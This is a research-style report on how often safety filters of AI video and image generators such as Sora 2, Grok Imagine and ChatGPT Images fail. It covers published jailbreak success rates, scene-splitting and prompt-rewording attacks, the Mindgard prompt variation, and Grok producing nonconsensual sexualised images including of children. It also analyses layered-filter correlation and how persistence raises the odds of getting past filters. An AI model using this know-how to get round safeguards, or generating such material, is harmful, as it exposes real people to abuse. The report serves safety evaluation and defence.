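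Prices for developers have fallen quickly this year. On 25 November the Chinese startup Sand.ai launched MAGI-2, which makes 30-second clips with sound for less than a sixth of the cost of Seedance 2.5, according to 自由時報's *AI影片生成再掀價格戰！MAGI-2一次生成30秒 費用不到Seedance 2.5的六分之一* (2026).

Consumer prices have been less consistent. *涨价与降价并存* (程, 2026) reported that ByteDance's Jimeng app raised the price of a 15-second video from 45 points to 120 this spring, then began charging 210 points to skip the queue. Waits had reached eight to ten hours on the first day Seedance 2.0 was fully open. In June, ByteDance began offering developers a smaller version of that model at half the standard price.

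Editing a ten-second 720p clip in Flow used to cost more than twice as much as generating a new one, but the two have cost the same since Omni 1.2 arrived. With Omni 1.1, an edit cost 40 credits, whatever the video's length or resolution, and a new ten-second clip at 720p cost 15. An edit or a new clip of that length and resolution now costs 30 credits, while a ten-second edit at 360p costs 10.

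## How often filters fail in published tests

Published failure rates for Sora 2 range from 0.3 percent to 86 percent. Much of that spread comes from differences in what each test counted as a failure and how many attempts it allowed, so the rates are hard to interpret without those details.

### OpenAI's own test

OpenAI took thousands of adversarial prompts from its red-teaming and sorted them by use case and policy area. It ran each one through a "helpful-only" version of Sora 2, which doesn't refuse requests, and graded the resulting videos. It then ran the public service's filters on the videos' frames, captions and audio transcripts. The table shows the share of unsafe content the filters blocked and the share of benign content they let through.

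| Category | Unsafe content blocked | Benign content allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 94.60% |
| Nudity and sexual content, with a real person's likeness | 98.40% | 97.60% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 99.11% |
| Nudity and sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.04% | 96.20% |
| Prohibited political persuasion | 95.52% | 98.67% |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 97.00% |

The violence filters missed about 5 percent of unsafe videos, compared with 0.3 percent for the self-harm filters. The self-harm filters also wrongly blocked the largest share of benign content, 5.4 percent, which is what a lower threshold would produce.

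If 2 percent of the videos on a live service broke a given rule, then at these error rates about 69 percent of the blocks for extremism would be correct, 39 percent for violence, and 27 percent for self-harm. The real percentages of correct blocks could be higher, because the benign videos in OpenAI's test also seem to come from adversarial prompts and may be harder to judge than ordinary ones.

OpenAI did not publish the number of videos in each category. If there were 1,000 unsafe self-harm videos, the filters would have missed three, and the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 0.1 to 0.9 percent. The table also has no row for fraud, copyright, false news reports or sexual content involving children.

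This test ran the filters on a fixed set of videos, so nobody tried again after a refusal. A real user succeeds on a given attempt only if the prompt filter lets the request through, the generator makes what the user wanted, and the output filter misses it. OpenAI's figures cover only the output filter. If the prompt filter passed 40 percent of prohibited requests and the generator produced the prohibited content for half of those, a 4.9 percent miss rate at the output stage would give the user about a 1 percent chance per attempt.

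That calculation may understate how often the filters fail, because it treats the stages as independent. A prompt that has passed one filter may lead to a video that the next filter also finds hard to judge. A persistent user can also look for such prompts, so OpenAI's figures can't simply go into the formula for repeated attempts.

### Outside tests of Sora 2

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, finished testing four video generators on 6 October 2025, six days after Sora 2's release. *Innovative AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic, Hateful and Violent Outputs* reports that ADL analysts gave each generator the same 50 prompts, all containing terms, symbols or names that extremists use. Sora 2 refused 30 of them, Google's Veo 3 refused 10, Hedra's Character-3 refused 2, and the first Sora refused none.

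Sora 2 made a video for 40 percent of ADL's prompts, while OpenAI's filters missed about 3 percent of extremist and hateful content. Both figures can be right because ADL counted every video as a failure, even if it matched the prompt only loosely, while OpenAI counted only videos it graded as unsafe. Many of ADL's prompts also relied on coded references. A grader who didn't recognise the reference would take the video for a harmless cartoon, and a classifier trained on that grader's labels would let it through.

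Sora 2 refused several prompts that ADL had reported to OpenAI after an earlier test of the first Sora. The refusals could reflect better filters in general or fixes for those particular prompts, and only a test with new prompts could show which.

NewsGuard's test covered false news claims, a category missing from OpenAI's table. Sora 2 produced videos for 16 of the 20 claims, or 80 percent, but with so few claims the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 58 to 92 percent. It produced videos for all five claims that came from Russian influence operations. Rubinson and Chomnalez left out six claims centred on named public officials because Sora 2 was already supposed to refuse videos of public figures. The result therefore applies to an area where the service's rules were weaker.

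### Academic tests

In 2024, Miao and colleagues ran the earliest broad comparison of video generators. They gave nine models 689 prompts from T2VSafetyBench and made one video per prompt. GPT-4 judged sampled frames, and at least three human volunteers watched each video in full. The table gives the share of prompts that led to an unsafe video. The averages weight all 14 risk aspects equally.

| Model | Average, human raters | Average, GPT-4 | Pornography, human raters | Public figures, human raters |
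|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Sora | 61.9% | 58.0% | 44.7% | 85.2% |
| Pika | 51.2% | 48.6% | 29.4% | 96.3% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 50.5% | 47.5% | 0.0% | 85.2% |
| Ying | 41.3% | 40.8% | 5.9% | 59.3% |
| Luma | 39.1% | 33.8% | 7.1% | 14.8% |
| Runway Gen-3 | 37.9% | 36.4% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Vidu | 35.2% | 36.2% | 3.5% | 25.9% |
| Kling | 27.2% | 30.0% | 4.7% | 48.1% |
| Open-Sora-Plan | 18.9% | 22.3% | 19.7% | 27.3% |

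No model did best in every category. Runway's Gen-3 let through no pornography but failed on every public-figure prompt, because none of the nine models had a specific check for public figures. Gen-3 and Stable Video Diffusion had output filters that caught sexual content, while Pika checked only the text of the prompt.

Open-Sora-Plan had the lowest average even though it had no filter for unsafe content. Miao and colleagues attributed much of this to its weakness as a generator, since it often failed to produce a recognisable celebrity or a legible trademark.

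Two years later, in *SafeGen-Bench*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested video generators with 392 pairs of starting images and prompts. They built the pairs so that the image should be harmless alone and the risk arises when the prompt sets it in motion. GPT-4o gave each video an unsafety score. The average was 17.1 for Runway's Gen-3 Turbo and 24.7 for Kling 1.0, which both rejected some requests, and between 31.0 and 44.5 for three open models. These averages don't show how often the filters failed, because an average of 17 could come from a few very harmful videos or from many slightly objectionable ones.

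Ma and colleagues also tested filters that checked only the text or only the image, which failed about 80 percent of the time across seven of the ten risk categories. This result supports OpenAI's decision to include a check in the first Sora that examined the uploads, prompt and output together.

Other researchers try to get past the filters and usually report an attack success rate. This is the share of test goals for which they obtained prohibited output within the query budget, the number of attempts allowed per goal.

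- *Jailbreaking on Text-to-Video Models via Scene Splitting Strategy*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, reports average success rates of 68.6 percent on Sora 2, 77.2 percent on Luma Ray2, 78.2 percent on Veo 2, 78.6 percent on Kling 1.0 and 84.1 percent on Hailuo, with no query budget in its abstract.
- *Between Safe Boundaries* (2026) reports success rates across six categories of 16 to 86 percent on Sora 2, 24 to 96 percent on Veo 3.1, 36 to 94 percent on Seedance and 34 to 82 percent on Kling 1, with at most three stages of searching per goal.
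- *T2V-OptJail*, a 2025 paper that tested Pika, Luma and Kling, gives only its improvement over an earlier technique in its abstract: 11.4 percent as judged by GPT-4 and 10.0 percent as judged by people.

In *Between Safe Boundaries*, attacks involving public figures had the lowest success rate of the six categories on every service. In 2024, public figures had been among the easiest targets. Services have since added rules and checks for real people's likenesses, which probably explains much of the change.

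### Evidence from image generators

Images show more clearly how much a classifier misses, because people can label many of them quickly. Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, switched off the external filters of five open image models and gave the models harmful prompts. Eight people then rated a sample of 1,500 images, including some made from harmless captions. They found violence in 89.2 percent of the images from gore prompts and sexual content in 47.6 percent of those from sexual prompts. The corresponding rates were 46.0 percent for hate speech, 43.6 percent for stereotypes and 34.5 percent for self-harm.

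Those rates describe what the models can make with the filters off. To find out what moderation would catch, Giakoumoglou and colleagues ran three widely available tools on the same images, using a threshold of 0.5. The table shows the share of harmful images each tool flagged.

| Content | OpenAI's moderation API | Amazon Rekognition | Google's ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 30.4% | 70.7% | 20.1% |
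| Violence and gore | 68.6% | 63.4% | 37.2% |
| Self-harm | 14.9% | 64.9% | 58.5% |
| Hate speech | 4.3% | 6.8% | 56.0% |
| Stereotypes | 8.2% | 0.0% | 31.7% |

Some of these failures look easy to fix. OpenAI's tool caught only 15 percent of the self-harm images, but it scored a harmful image higher than a harmless one about 95 percent of the time, so a lower threshold would catch many more. For stereotypes, all three tools ranked images about as well as random guessing would, and changing the threshold can't fix that. OpenAI's tool and ShieldGemma had no specific category for hateful or stereotyped images, so the researchers used the highest score in any category instead.

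The raters counted even mild depictions as harmful, which makes the tools look worse than a laxer standard would. These general-purpose tools also differ from the filters OpenAI built for Sora 2, and their results can't be carried over to video. The results are consistent with ADL's finding that hateful content is hard to catch when its meaning depends on context.

### Why the rates can't be ranked

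Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and each test measures its quantity accurately. The problems they describe are in chatbot tests, but the tests of Sora 2 have the same ones.

| Test of Sora 2 | What counted as a failure | Attempts per goal | Failure rate |
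|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Output filters passed content graded as unsafe | One fixed video | 0.3–4.9%, by category |
| ADL | Any video made from a hateful prompt | One prompt | 40% |
| Rubinson and Chomnalez | A video advancing a false claim | Up to three | 55% at first, 80% in total |
| *Jailbreaking on Text-to-Video Models via Scene Splitting Strategy* | An unsafe video | Not in the abstract | 68.6% on average |
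| *Between Safe Boundaries* | An unsafe video | Up to three stages | 16–86%, by category |

A test with many borderline prompts will report more failures than one with only clear violations. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that an earlier study had used as examples of prohibited political activity. Only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were plainly allowed. T2VSafetyBench has a similar weakness. Its trademark prompts include a woman running in branded trainers, which many services would have no reason to block.

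A request can also get past a filter without producing anything harmful. *VMDT* (2025), a benchmark for video models, therefore reports both how often a model fails to refuse an unsafe request and how often it produces harmful content. ADL's 40 percent is the first kind of rate, and the academic success rates are the second.

Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison of two techniques for getting past the safeguards of Meta's chatbot Llama 2. One had a success rate of 89 percent and the other 31 percent, but the first was scored on the best of 392 responses to each request and the second on a single response.

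In one study, researchers sent unaltered harmful requests to a small version of Llama 2, 50 times each, with its randomness turned up. For 83 percent of the requests, at least one response was judged harmful. In an earlier study, the best of 17 specialised techniques had reached 88 percent on the same model with a similar number of attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap is not exact, but repetition alone achieved a success rate that a reader might otherwise have credited to a clever technique. For video, the "three stages" in *Between Safe Boundaries* may mean more than three attempts, because one stage may involve several requests.

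**Judges.** Most academic tests use a language model to decide whether a video is harmful. In *VMDT*, GPT-4o looked at ten frames per video and agreed with human raters 86 percent of the time. If a judge is right 86 percent of the time about both harmful and harmless videos, and 5 percent of a service's videos are really harmful, the measured rate is

0.86 × 0.05 + 0.14 × 0.95 = 0.176,

or about 18 percent. The service looks more than three times as leaky as it is. When the true rate is 70 percent, the same judge reports about 64 percent. Errors of this size matter most for the best services, where nearly all the apparent failures could be the judge's mistakes.

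A judge can also be stricter with one service than with another. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each fail half the time and the judge is 80 percent accurate on both. The measured failure rates are still 60 and 46 percent, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system. This can affect rankings. In T2VSafetyBench, GPT-4 rated Luma safer than Vidu and Gen-3, but human raters rated it less safe than both.

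Kling's results differ widely between studies. In 2024, Miao and colleagues' raters found unsafe videos for 48 percent of the public-figure prompts and 31 percent of the violence prompts. *Between Safe Boundaries* reported 8 percent for public figures and 62 percent for violence with Kling 1, apparently using prompts from the same benchmark and no added technique. The company may have changed its filters, or the difference may come from the choice of prompts or the judge.

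*Between Safe Boundaries* also retested the scene-splitting technique on Kling 1 and found an average success rate of about 55 percent over six categories. The original paper reported 78.6 percent over 11. If those 11 include the same six, the other five can't explain the whole gap, because even a 100 percent success rate in all five would raise the average to only about 75 percent.

Almost all of these systems are now old, and none of the tests includes Kling 4.0 or Gemini Omni.

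### The missing figure

None of these tests shows how the success rate rises with the number of attempts on a current video service. NewsGuard's test, in which the count rose from 11 claims to 16, comes closest, but it covers 20 goals and three attempts on a service that has closed.

Repeated video tests take time, which may be one reason for the gap. *AssurAI* (2025), a Korean project on the risks of generative AI, ran each video prompt only once on Google's Veo 2 because the API was limited to ten generations a minute. In its image test, the safety mechanisms still blocked about 40 percent of the prompts after up to three retries.

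A study could measure the missing figure by choosing, say, 200 goals that clearly break a service's published rules and allowing 50 attempts at each under three conditions. In the first, the tester resubmits the same prompt. In the second, the tester uses rewordings written in advance. In the third, the tester sees each refusal or video before writing the next prompt. The first condition would measure the effect of chance in the generator and filters, and the difference between the other two conditions would show how much users gain from feedback.

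The main result would be a curve showing the share of goals achieved within one attempt, two attempts and so on up to 50. When the order of attempts doesn't matter, as with resubmission, every attempt can contribute to the whole curve. If c of n attempts at a goal succeed, the estimated chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Two successes in 50 attempts give an estimate of about 36 percent for ten attempts. The researchers would calculate this for each goal and then average the results. The formula doesn't suit a tester who learns, because later attempts differ from earlier ones. For that condition, they would record the attempt on which each goal first succeeded.

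Human raters should watch each video with the sound on, without knowing which service made it or which attempt it came from. The study should also include permitted goals, since a service could score well by refusing almost everything. Researchers need to report any account suspensions during the test separately, because these result from enforcement, not the filter.

The three conditions would need up to 30,000 clips, which would cost at most $21,000 at Omni 1.2's price of $0.70 for a ten-second clip at 720p. The requests would take 50 hours at *AssurAI*'s limit of ten a minute, and three raters per clip would spend a combined 250 hours or so watching. With 200 goals, a measured success rate of 20 percent would have a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points.

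Such a study would have to exclude sexual content involving children, because making it is a crime. For that category, outsiders will still depend on companies to publish tests of individual classifiers, such as OpenAI's test of its under-18 classifier for the first Sora.

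## What public incidents show about persistence

Blocking every retry would still let through videos that pass on the first attempt, as most of the successful ones did in NewsGuard's test of Sora 2. Public incidents can help show whether ordinary misuse follows the same pattern, provided there is some record of how much effort the user made. In many of these incidents, the user got the video with a plain request.

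### Requests that worked straight away

Ekō, a corporate accountability campaign group, tested Sora 2 in late 2025. According to Futurism's *OpenAI’s Sora Is Letting Teens Generate Videos of School Shootings*, Ekō's researchers opened four new accounts registered to 13- and 14-year-old boys and girls and used simple prompts to obtain 22 harmful videos, on themes including drug abuse, self-harm and school shootings. Ekō reported in *OpenAI’s Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist, and harmful content* (2025) that "even basic prompts" could produce such material.

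A blog post about the full report, flyingpenguin's *OpenAI Sora 2*, gives a success rate of 61 percent. If the 22 videos were the successes, Ekō made about 36 attempts. Some of the 22 may have followed a refusal and a rewording, but with so few attempts, most can't have taken much persistence. Ekō was looking for filter failures, so its rate doesn't estimate how often a teenager would have encountered one by accident.

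OpenAI had promised stronger protections for younger Sora users, including limits on mature output. Neither Ekō's statement nor Futurism's article includes a reply from the company. According to *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026), OpenAI wrote in March 2026, a day before news of Sora's closure, that it was still strengthening the app's guardrails and adding stricter protections for videos featuring children and teenagers.

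The largest public case involves Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI (which SpaceX absorbed in February 2026 and renamed SpaceXAI in July, as KQED reported). From the start, Grok Imagine, its tool for making and editing pictures and videos, produced sexual content with little effort from users. *Grok's 'Spicy' AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse*, a statement by RAINN, an American organisation against sexual violence, quotes the journalist Jess Weatherbed, who obtained topless videos of a celebrity in August 2025 the first time she used the tool, without asking for nudity.

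In late December 2025, Musk's social network X added a button for editing other people's pictures with Grok. Users soon asked for sexualised versions of photographs of women and children. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) estimated in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the total number of sexualised images at about 3 million in 11 days, including more than 23,000 of children.

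X and xAI blamed "adversarial users" who got round the safeguards with innocent-sounding terms, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's report on the two companies, *Commissioner-initiated complaints* (2026). That could be true of the first users and still explain little of the total misuse. Grok's account on X answered in public threads, so although the first person may have tried many versions of a prompt, later users could copy one that had worked. A service that checked each user's history separately would detect persistence only in the first account.

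Some requests were not disguised. *Elon Musk's Grok Still Generates Nonconsensual Sexualized Images Despite X's Promised Curbs* (Gairola, 2026) describes a February Reuters report that Grok was still producing sexualised images of real people in private use, even after users warned it that the subjects had not consented.

### Grok after the promised restrictions

X and xAI began their crisis response on 28 December. On 8 January they blocked Grok's account on X from answering requests for sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people, and restricted its image generation to paying subscribers. They extended the block to the other versions of Grok on 14 January.

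The research group AI Forensics sampled Grok's images on X and found that the share showing people in minimal attire fell from about half at the turn of the year to under 10 percent by 13–14 January (*AI-Generated Image Abuse*, 2026). This is better evidence than a handful of examples, but it can't separate the effect of the block from that of the subscriber limit. It also covers only X, and Grok's own website and app could still produce far more explicit material.

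Wording probably mattered more after the restrictions. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* reported that the restrictions stopped some of the more obvious approaches, but more inventive prompts still worked.

In June 2026, WIRED reviewed hundreds of public Grok Imagine links and found that dozens led to sexualised images and videos, some made without the subject's consent, Social Media Today reported. WIRED also reported that researchers said sexualised deepfakes of real people had become harder to make since January, and that users of specialist forums were complaining about stricter moderation, according to Antipov's *xAI обещала остановить дипфейки со знаменитостями в Grok Imagine* (2026). Guides to getting round the restrictions were also circulating publicly, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger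 des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

All of this is consistent with prohibited material taking more effort to make on the service than before. But a finished video doesn't show whether its maker succeeded on the first try, followed a guide or kept rewording the prompt. Dozens out of hundreds isn't a failure rate either, because Grok doesn't publish its output automatically, so WIRED could find only finished work that users had chosen to share.

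xAI and X did not answer questions about the material but removed it soon afterwards, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. In April, X's safety team had said that it prohibited explicit deepfakes made without consent and the use of its tools to undress real people.

One of the new files depicted a woman who had already taken legal action against xAI in January over earlier images. The Canadian commissioner's report lists reputational damage, psychological harm, lost work, and blackmail as risks for people in her position. Those risks don't depend on how many attempts it took to make the image.

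### A user who kept trying

The most detailed public account of a user repeatedly changing prompts comes from a lawsuit that xAI filed in July 2026 against a South Carolina man. According to Engadget's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (2026), the company alleges that he uploaded ordinary photographs of adults and minors to two accounts between 8 December and 18 February and asked for sexualised images and videos. The company says Grok refused on "numerous occasions" and that he repeatedly submitted edited prompts.

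The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* adds that the defendant allegedly opened accounts under false identities. He faces separate criminal charges and had not publicly responded to the civil complaint. If xAI's account is right, refusals over ten weeks did not stop him, even though xAI had extended its block to every version of Grok about halfway through that period.

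xAI has an interest in stressing how hard this user worked, because other plaintiffs hold the company responsible for what Grok makes. Ars Technica's *Lawsuit* (2026) describes a proposed class action with a very different allegation: that a man made about 7,000 sexual images of a girl from one photograph without Grok flagging any harmful behaviour. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the plaintiffs also accuse the company of failing to share enough information about an alleged perpetrator with the authorities.

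No court had ruled on either allegation when these reports appeared. In the first case, a stateful check could have used the run of refusals as a warning sign. In the second, there would have been no refusals, so the service would have needed another signal, such as thousands of images made from one photograph.

xAI's complaint also states that in 2026 the company had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, leading to at least 244 arrests, according to Maruf, in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*. These totals don't reveal how many of the users had reworded a refused prompt. The centre has also complained that xAI almost always leaves out key information, which makes more than 90 percent of its reports useless, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken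 by These Child Sex Allegations*.

### Regulators and the argument about effort

X and xAI told the Canadian commissioner that users are primarily responsible for what they generate. He disagreed, because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially. In June 2026 he found that both had broken Canada's privacy law.

According to the commissioner's report, xAI had earlier rated the occasional generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk, given its safeguards. These included a limit on how many queries people could make without logging in. Such a limit can slow down a few persistent people, but it does little against a crowd whose requests mostly work the first time. The commissioner found that xAI had not considered misuse by large numbers of users.

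X said that its response had roughly halved violations involving unwanted sexual content. The commissioner was not satisfied, because X didn't give a starting number and xAI gave no figures at all for the standalone app. He recommended suspending Grok Imagine until the companies could show that their safeguards worked. BNN Bloomberg's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026) reported that they declined and that he had no power to compel them. They did agree to quarterly reports with supporting statistics and to annual outside audits. xAI added that it was testing a system that would consider the context of prompts, which may or may not include earlier requests.

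The European Commission ordered X to preserve its documents about Grok, and authorities in India, Malaysia and France opened inquiries, according to Fortune (2026). California, the British regulator Ofcom and Ireland's data protection authority also began investigations. Malaysia and Indonesia imposed bans, but Indonesia later lifted its ban.

In November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX. Both states accuse Musk's AI companies of misleading consumers about Grok's safeguards, and Oregon also claims that offering Grok with such weak safeguards was unlawful (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). The cases are unresolved. The company again emphasized users' effort, saying that the people responsible had been "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards" and that it had acted promptly to tighten them. Its logs of prompts and refusals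 would be much better evidence of how hard users tried than either side's description.

### Patches and variations

People can also keep changing their prompts after a company fixes a known weakness. The clearest recent example concerns still images made by ChatGPT, not video. In June 2026 the BBC reported on work by Mindgard, a British company that looks for security flaws in AI systems. Mindgard had found that a slightly altered version of a widely known prompt led ChatGPT to make violent and sexualised images, though the prompt didn't ask for them.

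Mindgard had reported the problem to OpenAI in May and had apparently received no answer by 22 June, according to Malwarebytes. OpenAI did respond to the BBC, and InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026) reports that the company said it had investigated and added safeguards against this type of request, on top of its automatic moderation and human checks. The researchers then said they had found other ways past the safeguards. According to TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026), small changes to the prompts still worked.

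A company usually builds a patch from the examples it has seen. The patch will block those and some similar prompts, but it may miss others that get the same result in a different way, and someone who wants the prohibited image needs to find only one of them. The company could widen the patch, but that would cause more false refusals.

A patch can still be useful even if researchers get past it. If it blocks 80 percent of the variations that used to work, someone who tries variations at random will need about five times as many attempts on average. To judge OpenAI's patch, an outsider would need to know how many variations Mindgard tried before and after it.

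One company's patch also doesn't protect another company's service. In July, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that the technique worked on Grok too. OpenAI released its next image model in September, and its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes the safety system as having the same foundations as the previous one, with added safeguards.

### What incident reports leave out

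An incident usually becomes public because someone obtained prohibited material and someone else noticed it. The failed attempts stay in the company's logs. For example, 404 Media reported in *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Floods Social Media With Videos of Women Being Strangled* that an account on X had posted dozens of videos that broke OpenAI's rules. The videos don't show how many attempts each one took.

Even an accurate count of harmful videos can't show how common persistence is. A million people who each make one attempt with a 1 percent chance of success will produce about 10,000 prohibited videos, and so will 1,000 people who each make 1,000 attempts at the same odds. Stopping people after repeated refusals would prevent most of the second group's videos but none of the first group's.

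The reports are also a biased sample. Journalists and campaigners have limited time, and a failure that took one simple prompt makes a stronger story, so easy failures are probably overrepresented. Companies defending themselves in court have an incentive to present failures as hard to produce. Much of the recent evidence concerns Grok, and much of that is about edited photographs, so it is a poor guide to how often people persist with other video generators.

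Incident databases add their own errors. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects news reports about AI. Its AI-generated summary of the Canadian case, OECD's *Canadian Watchdog Finds X's Grok AI Tool Violated Privacy Laws* (2026), refers to "mandated corrective actions", but the commissioner could only make recommendations. It also presents millions of images as his finding, though he took no position on the exact number. Another entry, OECD's *OpenAI's Sora Sparks Deepfake Crisis and Emotional Harm* (2025), classes the spread of Sora deepfakes as an incident, although it states that its source article reported no specific case of harm. A count of such entries would measure news coverage rather than how often filters fail.

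## Making each separate check harder to pass

A service does not need a record of earlier requests to make each attempt less likely to succeed. Unlike stopping users after repeated refusals, this also reduces misuse by people who try only once. But a persistent user can keep trying, so these defences delay success more than they prevent it.

### Checking the finished video

Rewording a request may get it past a prompt filter, but an output filter checks the generated video and should still block the result if the new wording produces the same prohibited video. The user needs a prompt that passes the prompt filter and produces a prohibited video that the output filter fails to detect.

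OpenAI tested the first Sora's input and output checks for nudity and suggestive content on about 200 prohibited samples from early users, red-teamers and GPT-4. The input checks stopped 97.25 percent of them, and the input and output checks together stopped 97.59 percent. The output checks may therefore have stopped only one extra sample. For example, the percentages fit a set of 291 samples in which eight passed the input checks and seven of those also passed the output checks.

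The few samples that passed the input checks may have been borderline cases that were also hard for the output filter to classify. With so few samples, the true share passing both stages could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 5 percent. OpenAI tightened its thresholds after this test, particularly for uploads that included people.

Whether a harmful clip gets past an output filter also depends partly on chance. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, tested open video models behind a reconstruction of typical filters. For 32 percent of the harmful concepts they tried, changing only the random starting noise changed whether the attempt succeeded. Checking all 97 frames of a clip instead of eight would have caught about a third of the harmful clips that got through, but in the rest, each frame passed when checked individually. An experimental detector that used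 frame order ranked harmful clips above copies with shuffled frames about 74 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

*TrajShield* (2026) points out that an output filter can act only after the service has used the compute to generate the whole video. A prompt filter is therefore worth keeping even when the output filter is better.

### What each layer adds

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives the most detailed public figures on layered filtering, though they are for still images. OpenAI generated images from prompts designed to break its rules, and an automated grader judged each image ten times to reach a consensus. OpenAI then counted how many of the prohibited images each layer would have caught. It tested an instant mode and a thinking mode, in which the model reasons and uses tools before making the image.

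| Result | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Prohibited images | 685 (22.0% of all images) | 464 (6.7% of all images) |
| Caught by the image layer | 598 (87.3% of prohibited images) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt layer | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught only by the prompt layer | 60 (8.8%) | 49 (10.6%) |
| Caught by at least one layer | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
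| Missed by both layers | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

In instant mode, the image layer missed 87 prohibited images. The prompt layer caught 60 of them, so 27 reached the user. About three times as many (87) would have reached the user without the prompt layer, and almost six times as many (156) without the image layer.

The filters caught a smaller share of prohibited images in thinking mode, but the prohibited images that both layers missed made up 0.8 percent of all images, compared with 0.9 percent in instant mode. OpenAI had trained the thinking model to turn prohibited requests into safe ones, so the filters had fewer violations to catch. The remaining violations may also have been harder to recognise.

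At a success rate of 0.9 percent per attempt, a user would need about 80 attempts for an even chance of success if every goal were equally difficult. OpenAI ran its prompts more than once in thinking mode because the first run produced too few violations to measure the filters. It published only the combined totals, so readers can't tell how often a later attempt succeeded after an earlier one failed.

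OpenAI released Images 2.5 in September 2026 and said that language models check prompts against its policies. The earlier card had described text classifiers for this purpose. OpenAI also listed a check that examines an uploaded image and the prompt together to detect malicious edits. In a new test, the two versions of Images 2.5 showed the user a prohibited image for 1.09 and 1.41 percent of adversarial prompts, compared with 1.64 percent for Images 2.0, but OpenAI found no statistically significant difference in these rates.

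The Images 2.0 rate was higher in the new card than in April, probably because the test had changed. The new card also drops the results for individual layers, so outsiders can't tell how much the new prompt checks contributed.

Its results by category show how much depends on the filters. With the better of the two new versions, the filters blocked 89.1 percent of the sexual prompts, and 10.4 percent led to a harmless image. For hate, 87.7 percent led to an image that the grader considered harmless. The model may have avoided the hateful content, or the grader may have failed to recognise it. For extremism, the new versions showed no prohibited images, but the percentages suggest that OpenAI used only 39 prompts, and a true failure rate of 7 percent could still produce no failures in a test that small.

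### When layers miss the same cases

Suppose a prompt filter and an output filter each miss 5 percent of prohibited requests. If their misses are independent, 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent, of those requests will get past both. If they miss exactly the same requests, 5 percent will still get through.

Most real pairs of filters fall somewhere in between. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two layers that judge the same input:

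share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each layer misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The table applies the formula to two filters that each miss 5 percent. The last column assumes that the generator always makes what the user wants and that every attempt has the same chance of success, independent of the others.

| Correlation between misses | Missed by both filters | Attempts for an even chance |
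|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 277 |
| 0.1 | 0.73% | 96 |
| 0.3 | 1.68% | 42 |
| 0.5 | 2.63% | 27 |
| 1 | 5% | 14 |

Even a modest correlation between the filters removes much of the benefit. With a correlation of 0.3, a persistent user needs about a seventh as many attempts as with independent filters.

The layers in Images 2.0 missed prohibited images almost independently of each other. In instant mode, fully independent misses would have let through about 20 prohibited images. The actual number was 27, which gives a correlation of about 0.08. In thinking mode, 58 got through, compared with a predicted 56. One likely reason is that the image layer checks the finished picture, which the prompt layer can't do.

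Safeguards for text models seem to overlap more. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier study of seven safeguards in which every measurable pair had a correlation between 0.30 and 0.75. It also cites evidence that when models from different companies are both wrong, they usually give the same wrong answer. Buying a second filter from another supplier therefore doesn't guarantee independence.

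Alotaibi and Ahmed found that much of the overlap in their tests arose because some requests got through more easily whatever the safeguard. Estimates based on testing each safeguard separately understated how much harmful material got through the whole system. They also put the refusal rate for harmless test prompts at 60 percent, when the system actually refused 83 percent. A company should therefore test the complete system, including with people who can keep searching for a prompt that every safeguard misses.

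More filtering usually means more false refusals. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested five image services with harmful prompts and with harmless prompts chosen to look suspicious. The services that handled harmful prompts more safely also tended to refuse harmless ones more often (rank correlation 0.898). At one extreme, the web version of DALL·E 3 responded safely to 82.5 percent of the harmful prompts but refused 51.7 percent of the harmless ones. The figures for Stable Diffusion 3.5 were 19.5 and 2.0 percent.

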